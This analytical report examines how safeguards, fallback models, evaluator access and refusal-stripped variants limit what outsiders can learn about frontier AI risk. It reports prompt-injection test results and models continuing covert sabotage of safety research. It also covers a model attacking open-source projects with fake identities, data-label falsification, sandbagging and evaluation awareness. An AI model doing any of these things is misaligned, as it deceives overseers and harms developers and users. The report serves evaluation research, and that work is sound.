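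Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the safeguard by accident, since Anthropic expected it to affect only about one request in 3,300. A switch to Opus is easier to detect, because anyone can send the same prompts to Opus 4.8 and compare its answers with the suspect ones. Outside Anthropic, nobody had a known sample from the weakened version of Fable, and only partners could compare it with Mythos.

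*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), describes a case where outsiders did detect a switch. When Fable returned in July, many users insisted it had become less intelligent. The benchmarking group BridgeBench reran its tests and found within a day that the weights had not changed. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic published its own comparison of the 5.1 models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. According to paddo, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. He quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", and concludes that the safeguards lowered Fable's score by five points on work unrelated to hacking.

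The footnote is better evidence for this than the scores are, because Anthropic can see which tasks triggered a classifier and doesn't have to infer the cause from the scores. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, two identical systems would get scores at least this far apart about 7% of the time. An outsider without the footnote would need around 1,500 task attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

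The effect is much larger in the fields the classifiers are meant to cover. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives ExploitBench scores of 10.75 for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic writes that Fable performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because the classifiers hand such work over to that model. Anyone who judged the weights by Fable's results would therefore have underestimated their skill at writing exploits by about half.

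How a benchmark treats a block also affects the score. On two tests of office and computer work, Fable scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, according to the 5.1 system card as quoted by paddo. Counting a block as a failure makes the model look weaker than giving the task to Opus does, but neither result measures Fable's weights.

### Attacks that succeeded on the fallback model

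If a fallback model is easier to attack than the main model, the stack can create failures that the main model would have avoided. paddo made a strong version of this claim in his post's summary, writing that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Those tests covered *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. The user asks for nothing harmful and the model doesn't begin the harm on its own, so a successful attack is evidence about a third weakness, separate from misuse compliance and own-initiative harm.

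The figures in Anthropic's system card support the claim for two of the five tests. The table shows results without the additional probes that detect prompt injection. I calculated the approximate values from Anthropic's totals.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share answered by a fallback model | Successes when a fallback model answered | Successes when Fable answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks collected by Gray Swan | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
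| Coding, original automated attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 180 | 8 of about 920 |

In the two coding tests, every success did come from a fallback response. In the other three, some attacks succeeded against Fable itself. paddo also attributes the 21 successes on fallback models to the computer-use test, but they come from the browser test. Twenty of those 21 were against Opus 4.8. His broader point is still sound, because browser attacks worked about 14 times as often in sessions that had fallen back.

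Fable's results don't show that its weights would have resisted the attacks that defeated Opus. No attack succeeded in Fable's 2,826 direct answers, so the success rate on requests of that kind is probably below about 0.1%. But the classifiers diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have been the attacks most likely to work. Fable's perfect record could therefore reflect either robust weights or an easier set of attacks.

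The attacker's training may also have made Opus 4.8 look worse. Gray Swan developed its automated attacker against earlier Claude models and used it unchanged on the new ones, so it may have been better adapted to Opus 4.8 than to Fable. But the stronger attacker did succeed against the weights of Fable 5 and Opus 5, so newer models are not necessarily safe from it.

To settle the question, someone would have to send the same attacks to Fable 5.1 with the cyber classifiers off. If the weights resisted them, removing a safeguard against misuse would make a security partner whose requests never fall back to another model safer from prompt injection than a member of the public, at least in coding work. paddo notes that many of these tests involve cyberattacks, so the classifiers were right to react. He objects that they then send the most suspicious requests to a model with weaker defences.

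The same tests include a direct on/off comparison for another layer. Anthropic ran them with and without probes that inspect the results of an agent's tools for planted instructions. With the stronger coding attacker, the share of attacks that still worked varied widely between models:

| Model, with extended thinking | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share the probes let through |
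|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, including fallback | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |
| Fable 5, including fallback | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Opus 5, including fallback | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |

Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest to attack without the probes, but Fable 5.1 was the hardest with them. A test of the finished products would therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from a test without the probes.

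The last column also shows why a pass-through rate measured on one system should not be applied to another. The probes let through about a fifth of the successful attacks on Opus 5 and about four-fifths of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the few attacks that succeed against Sonnet are subtle ones that the probes also miss. An outsider who divided Sonnet's 15.8% by the 20% measured on Opus 5 would get an estimate of 79% for Sonnet without probes, four times the true figure.

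Most outsiders can't check such estimates by switching off the layers. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the probes always run, so the browser test without them used a configuration that no customer has. Anthropic also now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, to protect its more capable models. This is an understandable security measure, but it means Gray Swan's results for Fable 5.1 include the fallback model. Only Anthropic or a tester with an exemption could do the missing run without classifiers.

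## Outside testers with deeper access

A few outside organisations can test models in ways that the public product doesn't allow. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research. Their access differs from model to model, and it determines whether they can measure a model's compliance with misuse, the harm it does on its own initiative, or both.

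| Kind of access | What the tester gets | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before release | A snapshot of the weights from before launch | Either propensity, early enough to affect the decision to release |
| Safeguards off | The same weights without the outside filters, or a helpful-only variant | Misuse compliance on plain requests, and own-initiative harm in fields where the public gets a fallback model |
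| Full reasoning text | Everything the model writes before it answers, instead of a summary | Own-initiative harm that looks like an accident, because the text can show that the model knew it was breaking a rule |
| Token probabilities | The chance the model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word | Rare behaviour of either kind |
| Prefilling | The ability to write earlier turns, or the start of a reply, in the model's voice | Whether the model continues harm it appears to have begun, and whether a planted start gets help it would otherwise refuse |

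Testers need far less sampling when they can see token probabilities. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of answering a request with a particular harmful sentence. A tester who can only read answers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with token probabilities can calculate the sentence's probability almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, but only for wording they thought to check.

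Prefilling works because a chat model rereads the whole transcript before each reply. If a tester inserts a turn the model never wrote, the model will usually treat it as its own. Developers can generally insert complete turns through an API. Anthropic considers it more powerful to write an unfinished turn for the model to complete, and since Claude Opus 4.6 it has generally not let outside users do this.

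### Sabotage in a simulated AI company

The Institute has used this kind of access to test whether models would try to sabotage AI safety research without being asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which older Claude models worked as research assistants inside an AI company.

For Mythos 5, the Institute had a checkpoint from before the June 2026 release, the full reasoning text, and token probabilities through a non-public API. It ran two main tests. In the unprompted test, the model worked on research tasks without any nudge towards sabotage. In the continuation test, the testers gave the model a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun compromising the research, then observed what it did next.

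Mythos 5 never compromised the research in the unprompted test, and it was more willing than the other models to help with safety research. It did much worse in the continuation test.

| Result | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Actively continued the sabotage | 14% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
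| Reasoning and output diverged, in continued cases where the transcript included reasoning | 69% | 68% | 0% | 15% |

The Institute treats a mismatch between reasoning and output as covert behaviour. If Mythos 5 continued the sabotage equally often whether or not the transcript included reasoning, then about one run in ten with reasoning ended in covert sabotage (14% × 69%). The same calculation gives about 1.4% for Mythos Preview. The two models were about equally covert when they continued, but Mythos 5 continued seven times as often. The percentages in the last row for the other three models must be based on few cases, because those models rarely continued.

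Public users of Fable could hardly have found this. The model did not start the sabotage, so ordinary use would be unlikely to produce any for it to continue. A user who asks for sabotage is instead testing whether the model complies with misuse. A determined developer could insert false turns through the API, but would also have to simulate a convincing AI company. Without the full reasoning text, the developer would miss most of the covert cases. The setting might also trigger Fable's classifier for frontier AI development, and where fallback was on, the task would then go to Opus 4.8, which continued the sabotage only 1% of the time.

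A more standard audit showed little sign of the problem. The Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs ran Petri, an open-source audit tool, on Mythos 5 with 173 simulated scenarios. The model roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure, including overall misaligned behaviour. The testers reported no major new concerns but noted that Mythos 5 took the initiative somewhat more readily than other recent models.

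#### What the continuation result means

Anthropic does not consider the result actively dangerous, because the model was continuing actions it had not chosen. Anthropic also says it has seen similar results in prefilled tests of earlier models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Institute's comparison, in which three earlier models continued only 1% or 2% of the time, though Anthropic may have had other tests in mind.

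The Institute accepts that such a transcript may never occur in real use, and it is uncertain what the result implies about risk. But it describes several ways a model could end up partway through something harmful. A user's intentions might be unclear at first, small misdeeds might grow into larger ones, or an unusual context might change how the model behaves. One misaligned copy of the model could also pass text to other copies to make them behave the same way, much as a jailbreaker uses prefilling. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it elsewhere, although the Institute doesn't know whether the two are related.

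The result is probably best read as one of two factors in the rate of lasting sabotage, which is the chance that sabotage begins multiplied by the chance that the model continues it. If sabotage began in one research session out of 10,000, Mythos 5 would continue it in about 14 sessions per million and Opus 4.8 in about one. This difference matters only if sabotage begins, and the unprompted test suggests that it rarely does, at least in the situations UK AISI built. But UK AISI warned about its earlier case study that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the study's method might miss this.

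### When a model recognises a test

The larger difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, about to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, it called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out which behaviour would count as correct. It then decided only to alert someone. That may be a good response, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real pharmacy.

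The Institute measured awareness in two ways. First, it counted how often the models mentioned the possibility of a test. Mythos 5 never mentioned it in the unprompted test and mentioned it 1.3% of the time in the continuation test. These rates were low mainly because the Institute had found new ways to make its simulations realistic. Second, it showed the models real deployment data paired with synthetic copies and asked which was which. Guessing would be right half the time. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7.

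The new methods barely improved these direct scores, so a model may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't mention it. But comparing two samples on request is easier than becoming suspicious during a task, so the 84% doesn't show how often Mythos 5 noticed it was being tested. All four models could also reliably pick out the sabotage tests when asked. The Institute thinks this was partly because those tests had higher stakes than the everyday work it compared them with.

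Turning off the safeguards doesn't stop a model from recognising tests, because the recognition happens in the weights. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will then see sabotage in 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. Recognising a test can also make a model misbehave more than it would in real use, as seems to have happened with Fable in the vending simulation.

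Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to directly suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried this in 200 audit scenarios by weakening an internal pattern associated with behaving differently under observation. Mythos 5 then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, for example by accepting claims of permission that it couldn't check. But weakening some unrelated patterns changed its misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so the experiment is only modest evidence that awareness of testing was reducing the model's misbehaviour.

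Anthropic concluded that awareness probably did not undermine its overall assessment. It noted that pilot use inside the company had not revealed frequent or new kinds of worrying behaviour, and that Mythos 5 seemed to have trouble telling audits in real Anthropic codebases from ordinary work. Both points are reassuring about everyday coding, but less so about rare, high-stakes situations, for which Anthropic says it has no reliable source of comparable real transcripts.

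### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

The same difficulty affected tests of OpenAI's models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a new test by the Institute in which the model had to solve hard cybersecurity challenges. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The network was a simulation, with other AI models playing the part of the outside world.

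In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. It wrote malicious code and submitted it as a contribution, invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to gain their trust. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change in wording cut the rate by a factor of about 30, so a single figure for the model's propensity to attack would mean little without the instructions used.

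The reasoning text showed, as the actions alone could not, that Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every run of a subset where out-of-scope behaviour was more likely. It often exceeded them anyway. It also frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The Institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence about the real world. But such a belief is reassuring only if it is reliable, and other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their limits in real incidents.

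Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36% (36 of 100). When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 of them, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

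Apollo gave these results little weight, though they look good for Astra. The possibility of an evaluation came up in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for testing and could see the reasoning for only two of them. Given Astra's awareness of possible testing and the short time, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It also lacked access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

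### What the EU code asks for

Companies in Europe can now check their arrangements against written expectations. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose.

The code covers evaluators' access at two stages. For evaluations in a full risk assessment, companies that sign it commit to giving their testers adequate access, including any outside testers the code requires. As appropriate, this includes access to activations, raw model outputs, reasoning text, and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Under the code, 20 business days or more is suitable for most such tests, so Apollo's three days with Astra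 were very short by that standard.

After release, signatories commit to providing "an adequate number" of independent evaluators with free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question
- that version's reasoning text, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations against that risk, along with its reasoning text where available

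The company may choose how to provide access, such as through an API or on its own premises. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, but it can give fewer people access to the least protected version and impose stricter security on them. It also agrees not to train on the test results without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Its disclosure policy can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

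This is a real commitment, but much depends on how words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. Signatories don't have to provide post-release access to a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an already assessed model, or safer. They can also skip outside evaluation before release if an early search finds no qualified evaluators, provided they account for the added uncertainty. The post-release commitment applies only to models on the market, so it would not cover an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

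The wording about mitigations also fits misuse better than harm a model does on its own initiative. An evaluator who wants to know whether the public model would sabotage research needs to test the same weights without the outside filters, not a helpful-only variant. The code allows this, because it ties the choice of version to each risk and lists loss of control among the risks. But a company could reasonably read the example as telling it to provide only the helpful-only version. The code's list of access types also omits prefilling, which the Institute needed for its most worrying result on Mythos 5.

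### How far to widen access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can retrain a model and study its classifiers learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Providing secure access also takes specialist staff time, often shortly before a launch.

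Accidents are another risk. Cybersecurity tests usually run without the cyber safeguards, and in the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration had connected models without those safeguards to the open internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during the Institute's cyber tests in July 2026.

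Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with methods that other industries already use. Companies can provide deeper access through an API without handing over the weights. They can also give evaluators temporary accounts, log what they do, limit them to what each test needs, and have them read sensitive documents on site. A dedicated contact person and common standards would reduce the work for staff. These measures would help against theft and misuse, but preventing accidents like those in 2026 also requires test networks with no route to the internet.

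The main argument for wider access is that shallow tests miss dangerous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues add that more time and information can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result and check what caused it. Lasting access to the same version would let others repeat a test and make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already invite outside tests that no law requires. This argument is weaker, because it shows only that companies find the present level of access worthwhile.

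Evaluators have said they need more time to reach confident conclusions. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably could not fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The Institute also gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks to see whether it would cheat, but could not draw confident conclusions because of limited time and evaluation awareness. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers and found no mention of tests for scheming or misalignment at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

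The misuse objection is strongest for helpful-only models and for cyber and biology tests with the filters off. It is weaker for research into harm a model might do on its own initiative, because a tester can study sabotage in a simulated AI company without a model that will explain how to make a weapon. Access to the model's reasoning and longer test periods add little misuse risk, although the reasoning may contain trade secrets. Prefilling is riskier because it can also work as a jailbreak, but a company could leave its weapons classifiers on while testers use prefilling.

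Companies could therefore give more evaluators the reasoning text, prefilling and several more weeks to test, and reserve the least protected versions of the model for a small vetted group. The EU code already permits this. Anthropic requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. Much of the sabotage research can be done under that rule, but it would keep most outsiders from measuring what the model does in cybersecurity and biology without those classifiers.

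## Models retrained not to refuse: helpful-only variants and altered open weights

A helpful-only variant has different weights from the public model, unlike the version that partners use with the classifiers lifted. Applying evidence from the public product to such a variant therefore requires allowing for both the removal of the filters and the further training. The pass-through rate accounts for the filters, but there is no comparable number for the training, which may affect some kinds of behaviour far more than others.

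Retraining a model not to refuse changes its compliance with misuse most, because that is the purpose. The careful model described earlier gave harmful output in 1% of attempts, and the compliant one did in 86%. If a company trained both to comply, both would probably end up near 100%, so knowing the public model's exact rate would hardly help to predict the variant's. The important unknown is then how much the variant can do. People who make helpful-only variants aren't trying to change the harm a model does on its own initiative, so any change in that is a side effect.

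### How and why companies make them

To remove a model's refusals, a developer generally takes a finished or nearly finished model and trains it further, rewarding it for answering requests it would normally decline. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss shortly before OpenAI published its weights. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

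Retraining a model not to refuse doesn't simply return it to its state before safety training. Researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two schemes that train AI safety researchers, took open-source models that had only learned to predict text and taught them to follow instructions using just maths conversations. Some of these models often refused harmful requests anyway. A helpful-only variant has therefore learned something new, and it may have learned more than its makers intended.

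Companies test models retrained not to refuse because refusals can make a capability test worthless. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. After Wallace and colleagues retrained the model, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The released version's score had badly understated what the weights could do.

The fully trained Claude Opus 5 also refused the tasks Anthropic used to test whether it could run online influence campaigns, so Anthropic tested a helpful-only version. That version fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

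For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only version mainly where refusals might have lowered the score. It used this version for expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests about known biological weapons. For automated tests about novel weapons, it used the final model, which did not tend to refuse them. Anthropic's conclusions about biological risk therefore rest on tests of two different sets of weights.

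### Auditing the helpful-only Mythos 5

If the retraining had given the variant unwanted goals, they could have distorted the weapons tests. Anthropic checked for such goals with a reduced version of its behavioural audit, running about 1,450 investigations each on the variant and the standard Mythos 5. Anthropic left out the scores for cooperation with misuse, which are expected to get worse in a model trained to comply.

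The variant largely kept Mythos 5's very low rate of taking misaligned actions on its own initiative. Its apparent wellbeing and the consistency between its stated views and its actions changed most. It would recognise that an AI agent ought not to help with some misuse, then help anyway.

This is probably the best public evidence that own-initiative behaviour can survive the removal of refusals. Since Fable shares its weights with the standard Mythos 5, the result also gives everyday experience with Fable some bearing on the helpful-only version. But the audit had several limits:

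- The investigator could take only 50 actions per investigation and had no interactive sandboxes. Some of Mythos 5's worst habits, such as using credentials from outside its sandbox, appeared in just such environments.
- The variant came from an earlier snapshot than the final model. A side effect of the retraining could have cancelled out a difference between the snapshots, leaving the scores similar.
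- Anthropic published average severity scores, which can hide rare events. Even an audit that counted cases would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 1,450 investigations on each side.

The loss of coherence also makes the variant harder to study. When a model has been trained to comply despite objections in its reasoning, those objections no longer predict a refusal.

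### The sandbagging review

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on a test, for example to avoid the stricter safeguards that a high score would trigger. Developers make helpful-only models to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and sandbagging would defeat that purpose.

Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version, and the rest came from the standard Mythos 5's work on AI research and cybersecurity. A researcher then reviewed the nine cases that scored above a low threshold.

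In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper effort. In two others, the task involved getting a DNA order past manufacturers' safety screening, and the model's reasoning indicated that it did not intend to try very hard. The ninth case was harmless, since the model only declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved a program's measured speed. That leaves 8 of the 1,700 biology transcripts, or about 0.5%, flagged for leftover hesitation.

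Anthropic thinks this hesitation probably did not change its conclusions much. The variant did not appear to do significantly worse work in these cases, and it generally pointed out the weaknesses of its answers, so a human expert would have noticed any reluctance and overcome it. Several of the most important tests also used harmless tasks, where the hesitation would not arise.

These are good reasons, but they depend on the model showing its hesitation. The grader could judge only what the variant wrote, so a model that quietly held back would have passed. In at least one transcript, the variant recognised that it was probably in a test and partly justified helping on that basis. It might be a little less forthcoming with a request that looked real.

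### What went wrong in other variants

The fellows' study found much more trouble. It covered three helpful-only Claude models and two altered versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Helpful-only model | Main problems |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional misaligned answers, usually a wish for fewer restrictions; went along with users' delusions |
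| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often still refused harmful requests; expressed regret after complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sandbagged when given a goal; sometimes still refused; went along with delusions |
| Jinx, made from Qwen3-32B | Often badly misaligned, for example wishing for world domination; expressed regret; went along with delusions |
| An altered Qwen3.5 | Some misaligned answers; went along with delusions; strongly favoured the Chinese government's positions |

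Most of these models also kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. An operator couldn't rely on a protective prompt like the one xAI used for Grok 4 to make such a model safe for customers.

Removing refusals can expose a bias in the underlying model. On questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the standard Qwen3.5 refused about 21% of the time and gave an answer slanted toward the government's position 72.5% of the time. The altered version never refused, but 96.5% of its answers were slanted this way. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 showed no such censorship, so the bias came from Qwen's original training.

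#### Two results on sandbagging

The finding about Opus 4.5 seems to conflict with Anthropic's review of Mythos 5. The fellows gave the model simple arithmetic problems and a system prompt that set a goal. The model then came across information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the standard version, reasoning explicitly that the goal mattered more than accuracy.

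Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different reasons to hold back. In a biology test that simply sets a task, the model gains nothing from a poor score, so any reluctance has to come from what remains of its harmlessness training. The arithmetic test gave the model a motive to score poorly, and Opus 4.5's failure there looks like excessive obedience to an assigned goal, a plausible result of training a model to comply with everything. Anthropic's review would not have found this tendency in Mythos 5 even if the model had it.

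The models also differ, and Anthropic may have trained them differently. The other helpful-only models in the study sandbagged less than their standard versions or about as much, so the effect is not universal. The gap for Opus 4.5 may also be misleadingly large, because the standard version often recognised the arithmetic test as an evaluation and rejected the setup. It might sandbag more in a situation it took to be real.

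A company that wants to trust its dangerous-capability tests should therefore check each variant separately, with and without a competing goal. The sandbagging is also hard to assign to either of the two propensities discussed here. The operator supplied the goal, so the model did not act entirely on its own initiative, but nobody asked it to fake a low score.

#### Does the training itself cause the problems?

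Nobody outside the companies knows how they made most of these variants, so the fellows trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training on examples of harmful compliance, with maths problems mixed in, reproduced many of the faults. Misalignment generally grew with more training. When the fellows replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no egregious misalignment, so the harmful examples were probably responsible rather than retraining itself.

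The fellows then tried to teach the models a coherent helpful-only character, using a written description of how such a model should behave. This reduced the misalignment, the regret and the political censorship, and made the models more willing to follow a system prompt that told them to refuse. The models still went along with delusions. Versions that were also trained on synthetic documents about the character did more sandbagging than before, sometimes without being given any goal.

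*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported an earlier sign of the same thing at OpenAI. A helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, apparently a side effect of how OpenAI had made it. Later training on some harmless data raised the score as much as threefold. Ordinary training may therefore amplify a small fault when someone adapts a helpful-only model for a new job.

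Removing refusals doesn't always make a model worse in other ways. The helpful-only Mythos 5 kept its low rates of misaligned action, and the fellows' better-trained models lost most of their misalignment. The side effects seem to depend on the retraining method as well as the starting model. Nobody can predict them just from how the public version behaves, or just from knowing that the refusals are gone.

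### Altered open weights

Only the company can make a helpful-only variant of a closed model, but anyone can make one of an open-weight model. The Irish Times article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes tests that the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice ran on several altered models in May 2026. The Financial Times used a freely available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

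The tool's maker told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and one user can download many models. But WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also reports growth, with over 6,000 models altered in this way listed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 600 in 2024.

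Google replied that this was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models carefully before release. Developers have not yet found a reliable defence. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

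Most of the sources of evidence discussed so far do not exist for these copies. The developer receives no logs from a copy that someone runs at home. Users may notice faults, but someone who uses such a copy for a crime is unlikely to report them. The share of faults that becomes public may therefore be close to zero, so a lack of reported incidents shows very little.

### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

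Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues argued that the key flaw in reporting how often a released model refuses is that determined attackers won't use the released version. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity to see how capable it could become.

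Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of the main biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Retraining barely changed the cybersecurity scores, because the original model had never refused those tasks and extra practice improved its scores only within the margin of error. Every version failed completely in the harder simulated networks unless it got hints.

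Tests of the released model would therefore have been a fair guide to the altered one in cybersecurity, but a very poor guide on the biology questions that the released model refused. This suggests checking whether a model attempted a task or refused it. If it tried and failed for lack of skill, the result is probably some evidence about altered copies too, but a refusal is no evidence of their abilities.

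OpenAI used these findings to support its decision to publish the weights. An outside group, METR (2025), reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the thresholds for calling a model's capability "High". OpenAI had argued for release by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had placed below that level. Because the thresholds were unpublished, outsiders could check this comparison more easily than the standard OpenAI had used to rate o3.

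METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for improvements that it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea or what a better-funded attacker might achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Their result is still a lower bound, though a better one than a test of the released version would give.

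The study is also more than a year old, and its reassuring results apply only to gpt-oss. Open models have since become much better at cyberattacks. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

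The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case retraining tests as a necessary step before an open release. It points out that a developer has to consider a range of possible altered versions, because people won't all use the same one. If 1% of altered copies had become seriously misaligned, a tester who picked 20 copies at random would have only about an 18% chance of including even one misaligned copy.

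### From a hosted copy to an altered one

Many people first use an open-weight model through a hosted service, which may have its own filters. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In the eleven days between, outsiders could test only the hosted version, although anyone would soon be able to alter the model. How much could those tests have shown about altered copies?

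#### Misuse

Tests of a safeguarded model could have shown little about how readily a version stripped of its safeguards complies. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Across all the models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. Two of the models had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, so their users would hardly need a cover story. The unaltered models' behaviour depended heavily on the reason the user gave. Across the whole sample, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

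Hosted tests are more useful as evidence of capability. The government testers found that Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so its 17 steps are a reasonable lower bound on what an altered copy could do with the same tools. A successful jailbreak also shows that the knowledge is in the weights, and an altered copy can probably use that knowledge without the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause.

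Removing refusals can also damage a model, so an altered copy may be less capable than the original. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that this is a particular risk with the largest models. But a careful attacker can test several altered copies and keep the best one, so the average damage is a poor guide to the threat.

#### The model's own initiative

Results from hosted tests probably carry over better for harm that a model does unasked than for harm that users request, since neither the host's misuse filters nor the removal of refusals is aimed at unasked harm. But they may still carry over poorly. The altered Qwen3.5 in the fellows' study gave some misaligned answers, and a separate experiment found changes in a task that didn't involve refusals.

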